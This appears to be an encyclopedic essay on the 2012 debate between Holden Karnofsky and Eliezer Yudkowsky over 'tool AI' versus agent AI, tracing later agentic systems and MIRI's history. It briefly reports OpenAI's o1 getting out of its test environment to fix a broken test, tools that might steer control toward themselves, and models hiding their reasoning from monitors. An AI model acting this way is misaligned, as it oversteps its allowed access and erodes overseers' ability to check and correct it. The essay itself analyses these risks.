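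Nobody approves each correction that a car's stability control makes, but engineers tested the system before anyone drove the car. This is close to Karnofsky's fourth step, which allows automation after a system has earned trust. Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that people stop approving individual actions, but weaker evidence that they stop too early.

### The cost of approval

The essayist Gwern Branwen, who comments as gwern, proposed a test. In 2012 people flew most military drones by remote control, and he asked whether drones would be doing the same work autonomously in a decade or so. He expected that they would, and explained why with Amdahl's law, a rule about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, of which a person spends 10 approving the machine's plan:

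| Machine's time (minutes) | Approval (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Share spent on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 91% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

If a person takes ten minutes to approve a plan, skipping approval saves a tenth of the total time when the machine needs 90 minutes, and ten-elevenths when it needs one. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the machine gets faster. This matters more in tasks where ten minutes is too long to wait, such as air defence, than in tasks like choosing a cancer treatment.

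Gwern also quoted an account by Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studies financial markets. A trader made a sign error in a program, which then kept doubling its positions. The firm lost $3 million in the 52 seconds he took to notice and stop it. An automated check would have caught the error sooner, but the firm had stopped using it because it slowed trading. The firm knew the risk and removed the safeguard anyway, as Gwern's argument predicts.

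The drone test has come out mostly in his favour. About ten years later, he pointed to reports that autonomous drones might already have attacked people in Libya. In Ukraine, software now guides drones through the last part of an attack, but people generally still choose the target.

Muehlhauser's reply added the problem of competition between teams. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. The argument holds even if no single team is likely to be reckless. If each of seven teams independently has a 10% chance of building an agent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

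Muehlhauser acknowledged that Karnofsky had never said tools alone would be enough. Karnofsky hoped they would help people build a safer agent. Commenters pointed out that the seventh team is also a problem for the institute's own plan, because a reckless team could finish before the careful one had its theory. One of them thought a Friendly agent had an advantage because it could stop later rivals itself, whereas a tool could only advise people on how to stop them, perhaps too slowly.

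On 1 August Karnofsky answered the efficiency argument by saying he expected the tool approach to produce a useful AGI faster than any approach that relied on Friendliness theory. He thought that if he was wrong about this, the theory would be of little value anyway. His prediction is about how quickly people can build a system, while Gwern's arithmetic is about how quickly they can use one. They could both be right, in which case developers would build a tool first and then let it act.

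### Why a tool might not stay one

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later gave two reasons to expect this. An agent is worth more to its owner because it completes the task itself. It should also learn and reason better, because it can choose which data to collect, how long to think and which outside programs to use. The second reason counts against Karnofsky's 2011 sketch, where the data were fixed. Gwern also warned that a question-answering system allowed to act on the world could make its questions easier by simplifying or controlling whatever they are about.

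*Tools want to become agents* (2014) makes a related argument about the plans themselves. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. The tool is one of those resources, and it may be better at getting things done than anything else they own, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent. The tool could recommend this without any wish to act, just by comparing the options accurately. A person would still have to accept the plan, so Karnofsky's safeguard would work as long as people were willing to reject the highest-scoring plan.

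### From advisers to agents

*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* tried to score the debate in April 2023. It treated Karnofsky's statement that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work" as a prediction. ChatGPT had been released four months earlier, and chat systems could discuss almost any subject but mostly left it to the user to act.

One reader replied that both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems had become far more general than Karnofsky's side expected but showed very little agency. Another thought the industry was clearly moving toward agents, and was willing to admit a serious mistake if, five years later, the leading systems still could not carry out long series of actions on their own.

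That reader waited less than five years. In 2025 and 2026, developers turned language models into agents that search the web, operate computers, and write and test software. By late 2026, the leading models could often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Chat systems were in use for years before agents arrived, which supports Karnofsky's view of what would come first. The way developers built them also supports him. Nobody proved a language model safe before running it, and companies ran their models, examined the results and adjusted them, much as in his second step. The arrival of agents supports Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Gwern on what people would do next. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command, but many also let the user turn these requests off. Users can do that after long experience with a reliable system, as Karnofsky recommended,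 or because the requests are annoying.

Commercial demand explains much of the change. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies are trying to build agents because users want them. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The example supports the view that agents find ways to complete tasks that their developers did not plan. It is weaker evidence about systems that can only display text, because o1 could already run commands.

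It has become less certain that people can still read the reasoning behind a plan. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which has given reviewers something close to the explanations Karnofsky wanted. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. That favours Yudkowsky, who expected capable systems to be hard to read unless their designers worked to keep them readable.

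## Whether tool AI would make the institute's work unnecessary

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that the institute would have little left to do if Karnofsky was right about tools. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he wrote that even if tool AI were the best approach, he would assemble mostly the same team to build a planning oracle.

### Similar parts, similar specialists

Yudkowsky described a Friendly AI programmer as someone who can read the mathematics of a design and see what the machine would do. Such a person would notice the problem with AIXI's reward, and also that the equations treat AIXI as separate from the world it acts on, so it might drop an anvil on its own head. Given a decision rule, they might see that anyone could blackmail an agent that followed it, and look for a better rule.

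Karnofsky seemed to think that this skill applied only to agents. Yudkowsky replied that an agent and a planning oracle would look much more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both need a model that predicts the world, and the designers of either need some way to find the user inside that model.

Yudkowsky thought it unlikely but not impossible that people could build a superhuman oracle that never rewrote itself. If they could, they would avoid the problems that come with self-modification, and he would care less about recruiting people with experience in reflective mathematics, the study of formal systems that reason about themselves. But he thought this would remove "only one dimension of the work".

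Yudkowsky illustrated the overlap by imagining someone who believes that an expert in optimising sales for an orange company could not do the same for a banana company. A commenter objected that this assumed what he had to prove, because everybody knows that selling oranges is like selling bananas, while the dispute was over whether building an oracle is like building a Friendly agent. Another commenter answered that the analogy only had to make his position clear, since the arguments for it were in the rest of the essay.

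The fruit comparison adds no evidence, so the case that the institute's work would still be needed depends on the parts that tools and agents share. Karnofsky's planner had to predict and score outcomes, as an agent would. The fixed display Karnofsky wanted would remove one reason to model the user, but a program that plans a patient's treatment would still have to model the patient.

Tool AI would also make more of the institute's work unnecessary than Yudkowsky suggested, because the institute had put much of its mathematical effort into self-modification. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser described the researcher Paul Christiano's work on "probabilistic metamathematics", which deals with how a formal system can assign probabilities to statements about itself. A team that gave up on self-modifying AI could employ the same people, but it would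 have less use for theory like this. Yudkowsky's argument therefore defends the institute's hiring plans better than its existing research.

Karnofsky had also suggested that a tool could work out a theory of Friendliness for us. Yudkowsky would not call this impossible, since human philosophers do something similar. However, he thought building such a program would be as hard as the whole problem of Friendly AI, because anyone who had one could ask it which AI to build. Deep Blue's programmers did not know its moves in advance, but they understood exactly what work it was doing. But Yudkowsky did not see how anyone who didn't already know the answers could write a program that would reliably solve philosophical puzzles. This is less of a difficulty for the mathematical parts of the theory, where people can often check a proof they could not have found.

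### The charge of neglect

Karnofsky had written that the lack of published material on tool AI was one of the things that bothered him most about the institute. Yudkowsky answered with a list of people who had thought about advanced AI and favoured something else. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that value a certain kind of complexity in what they perceive. Ben Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Bill Hibbard had all written that it was silly to pursue Friendly AI when the solution was obvious, but they disagreed about the solution. The leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, spent three and a half pages on Friendly AI and AI risk without mentioning tool AI. Yudkowsky concluded that tool AI might be the right idea, but was not so obviously right that the institute had been negligent.

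Some commenters disputed the list. One said that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins considered tool AI the most likely approach. Another added Terry Winograd, Roger Schank and Douglas Lenat, and pointed out that even fewer researchers had found Friendly AI an obvious approach, so if unpopularity were a reason not to investigate tool AI, it would also be a reason not to investigate Friendly AI. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had offered the list only to explain why the institute had not discussed the idea before Karnofsky raised it. The heading of that part of the essay, "Why we haven't already discussed Holden's suggestion", supports the defender.

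Yudkowsky did not claim that the idea of tool AI was new to the institute. According to one commenter, people at the institute and the Future of Humanity Institute had discussed it as one topic among many, but had not singled it out to write about at length. Karnofsky's complaint was about the institute's publications, so the commenter confirmed the fact behind it and disputed only how much that fact mattered.

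In his summary of 1 August, Karnofsky agreed that the institute could not respond to every possible critique, but he thought it should anticipate the stronger ones. Whether the tool argument was one of these depended on how convincing a reader found it. A commenter objected that nobody else seemed to have distinguished tools from oracles, so the institute could hardly have anticipated the argument. But Karnofsky had explained his idea to Tallinn in May 2011, and people connected with the institute had already argued with him about related points by then. Yudkowsky's list is a good excuse for the years before that conversation but a weaker one for the year after.

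### The case for full-time specialists

Yudkowsky thought his most important point was probably that judging which AI designs are safer takes skills built up over years. He wanted society to train specialists in AI safety, as it trains professionals to price interest-rate options. In his view, anyone who decided to build a planning oracle should understand how much risk it avoids by not rewriting itself, and exactly what people gain by having a person approve each plan. He said he had given this last question substantial thought but had not made much progress on stating the answer precisely.

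Yudkowsky compared his position with Karnofsky's own. Many people, he argued, think an institute for rating charities is pointless overhead, especially if they are sure their favourite charity is the best. They have never studied marginal utility, the benefit of a little more of something, and do not know what they are missing. Yudkowsky accepted that Karnofsky might not know whether the Singularity Institute was doing its job well, but objected to the suggestion that nobody needed to do the job.

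One reader found the comparison convincing but off-putting. Another thought the need for specialists was the essay's best argument, but was unsure that it gave anyone a reason to donate to this particular institute, which was what Karnofsky had to decide. Karnofsky answered that if developers make AGI safe by ordinary testing and revision, safety will depend mainly on their own competence and care. He found it unclear what a separate team of Friendliness specialists would add.

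AI companies now employ many full-time safety researchers, so the profession Yudkowsky asked for exists. Much of its work involves experiments on existing systems, often inside the companies that build them, which is closer to what Karnofsky expected.

### The estimate of over 90%

Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from a supposedly Friendly AGI above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the work.

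A commenter pointed out that this could mean two things. The experts might say they were highly confident that the AI was safe, and be wrong nine times out of ten. Or they might say only that they had looked hard and found no mistake, though there could still be one. The commenter found the first very implausible, but did not think it obviously wrong to expect disaster in the second case. Yudkowsky said he had taken Karnofsky to mean the second.

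In his essay Yudkowsky had argued that the estimate depends on what the team does. A proof that an AI will keep its goals when it rewrites itself is no help if the goals are bad. If Karnofsky was imagining a team that relied on such a proof alone, 90% was too low. But a good team would put most of its effort into choosing the right thing to prove, and would give the AI ways to detect its makers' errors. Yudkowsky wanted to know how Karnofsky could be so sure the team would fail if he had allowed for all that. Human wishes are complicated, but the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, so there are a limited number of things to get right.

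The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that Karnofsky did not have to know of a flaw that all the experts would miss, because they might share his doubts. Another commenter argued that people can expect a rocket to fail without knowing which part will break. General AI is hard, this commenter said, Friendly AI is harder, and people usually fail on their first try at anything so difficult. Yudkowsky replied that someone who had given the first crewed space shuttle launch a 90% chance of exploding, just because it was big and new, would have been wrong. The example is fair, since the shuttle carried a crew on its first flight into orbit, but NASA had spent years testing the engines on the ground, and nobody knows how to test a superintelligence that safely.

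A finite problem can still be too hard. Suppose that a design has 50 hidden flaws, that any one of them is fatal, and that the team has the same independent chance of fixing each:

| Chance of fixing each flaw | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|
| 95% | 92% |
| 99% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 5% |

Karnofsky's estimate makes sense if a team fixes 95% of the flaws, while Yudkowsky's optimism requires something closer to 99.9%. They could agree that the number of flaws is finite and still disagree about the outcome.

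### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser's July reply relied on Yudkowsky's essay for two points, the need for specialists and the hidden dangers of tools. He sounded closer to Karnofsky on the difficulty of Friendly AI, and added further ways it could fail, such as an AI's values changing for the worse when it revises its model of the world. He also wondered whether Friendly AI might be an incoherent idea, since the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible but there is no such proof yet for a stable Friendly agent.

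Yudkowsky argued that Karnofsky's first objection, about the danger of a supposedly Friendly agent, "punts to" the second, about tools. Both sides agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, so the danger counted against the institute only if there was a safer alternative. If tools were not that alternative, the first objection established only that a theory of Friendliness could reduce the risk but not remove it, as the institute had always said.

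A 90% chance of disaster is indeed a reason to drop an approach if another has a 50% chance, and to support it if all the others have 95%. But Karnofsky denied that his first objection depended on tools. Even if tools were no safer, he said, there might be safer approaches the institute had not thought of, including some that only later technology would make possible. Muehlhauser felt they were talking past each other. He said that a self-improving agent was only one of the designs the institute was considering, and that choosing between designs was part of its work.

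He treated Karnofsky's plan to use tools to help build a safe agent in the same way. A Friendly AI team might well use tools if it could find a safe way to do so, but it would still need its experts to judge whether the way was safe. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had raised a difficulty with asking a tool whether a particular self-modifying AI was safe to switch on. Nobody had the mathematics to predict what such an AI would do, so it was unclear how programmers could build a tool that predicted it. If the tool failed to answer, people might not take that as a reason to wait.

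Muehlhauser also rejected Karnofsky's third objection, that the institute's case needed many specific things to be true. He wrote that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people like, that research can improve the odds, and that people should start now. None of this requires an AI to improve itself suddenly. The argument is broad enough to hold even if AI develops in many unexpected ways, but that breadth also means it doesn't help much in deciding which research to fund.

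Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get impressive endorsements, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He said it had spent most of its effort on building a movement because a research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, and there had not been enough money or interest to start one. Karnofsky had written that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, although he thought it should have some funding. Muehlhauser answered that reforming the institute would be easier than starting again.

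### Three possible missions

On 1 August Karnofsky wrote that the replies left him unsure what the institute was for. He saw three possibilities:

1. It was putting together a team to build a Friendly AI itself.
2. It was developing a theory of Friendliness that other teams could use.
3. It was trying to reduce the risks of AGI by whatever means worked.

Karnofsky granted that several of his criticisms lost force if the institute's mission was broad, because a group that will study any design has not wasted its time when one design turns out badly. But a broad mission also makes it much harder for donors to judge a group by comparing it with its rivals and seeing whether it delivers what it promised, so he thought they should require stronger evidence that the team was exceptional.

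Muehlhauser had offered three achievements: Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, his Harry Potter fan fiction and an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not find them sufficient. Tallinn had made a similar case in the 2011 exchange. When asked whether the institute had produced papers or tools likely to make AI friendly, he said that he knew little of its research and that its main contribution by far was to point out the problem.

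The LessWrong commenter Wei Dai asked Karnofsky what achievements would be enough for the third mission, and how likely an organisation with those achievements was to appear within five or ten years if donors saved their money. Muehlhauser wanted to know too. These were good questions, because a standard that no new organisation could meet would rule out the whole cause.

### What the participants did later

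Karnofsky was still unclear about the institute's mission in October 2013, when he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser together with Dario Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He asked whether the institute, by then renamed MIRI, should be planning to build its own Friendly AI or producing research for everyone. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing safety results to some random AGI project 30 years later. He said the project did not have to be MIRI's own, but its developers would need to have taken safety seriously from the start. Muehlhauser said that MIRI had moved to technical research that year, partly because other groups had taken over its work on strategy and community building. This gave MIRI the kind of narrower mission that Karnofsky had said was easier to judge.

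Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system trained by statistical learning into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, if people understood the algorithm and it only formed beliefs about the world. He was nervous about parts that choose policies, especially policies for changing the system itself. This resembles Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, applied to the parts of one machine. Karnofsky's planner would fit both categories, since it predicts outcomes and selects a policy.

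Yudkowsky also doubted that statistical testing could give even a 90% chance that a superintelligence would behave well, because the system would work under conditions that no test had covered. But he thought that a team with a real 90% guarantee could almost certainly raise it to 99.99999%. Steinhardt disagreed that safety had to come first. In his view, the more technical safety work people did, the later in development they could add safety.

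In *conversation on existential risk*, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed another disagreement from 2012, about how much more extinction matters than other catastrophes. Karnofsky thought the distinction was not very important, since any unprecedented disaster might permanently end the growth of the past few centuries. Yudkowsky replied that a 90% chance of losing the whole future is 90 times as bad as a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought most of the dangers on the institute's list were far more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction. He did agree that self-improving AI could come as a surprise.

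In 2016 Karnofsky explained that he had changed his mind about AI risk. He had once guessed that experts had good reasons not to worry, and thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. After learning more about the field, he concluded that no established discipline had the relevant expertise. This conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's argument for specialists.

Karnofsky was then leading Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell Labs. It gave MIRI $500,000 the same year, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. It committed another $3.75 million in 2017, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's results. In 2020 it recommended about $7.7 million. Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the company Amodei leads, in 2025.

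Yudkowsky later became more pessimistic than the estimate he had disputed. In their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argued that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they called for an international halt. By then MIRI had turned mainly to policy and public communication, which fits the third of Karnofsky's missions better than the first. Yudkowsky's pessimism is compatible with his claim that the problem is finite. In 2012 he wrote that he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong, and he no longer expects humanity to have either.
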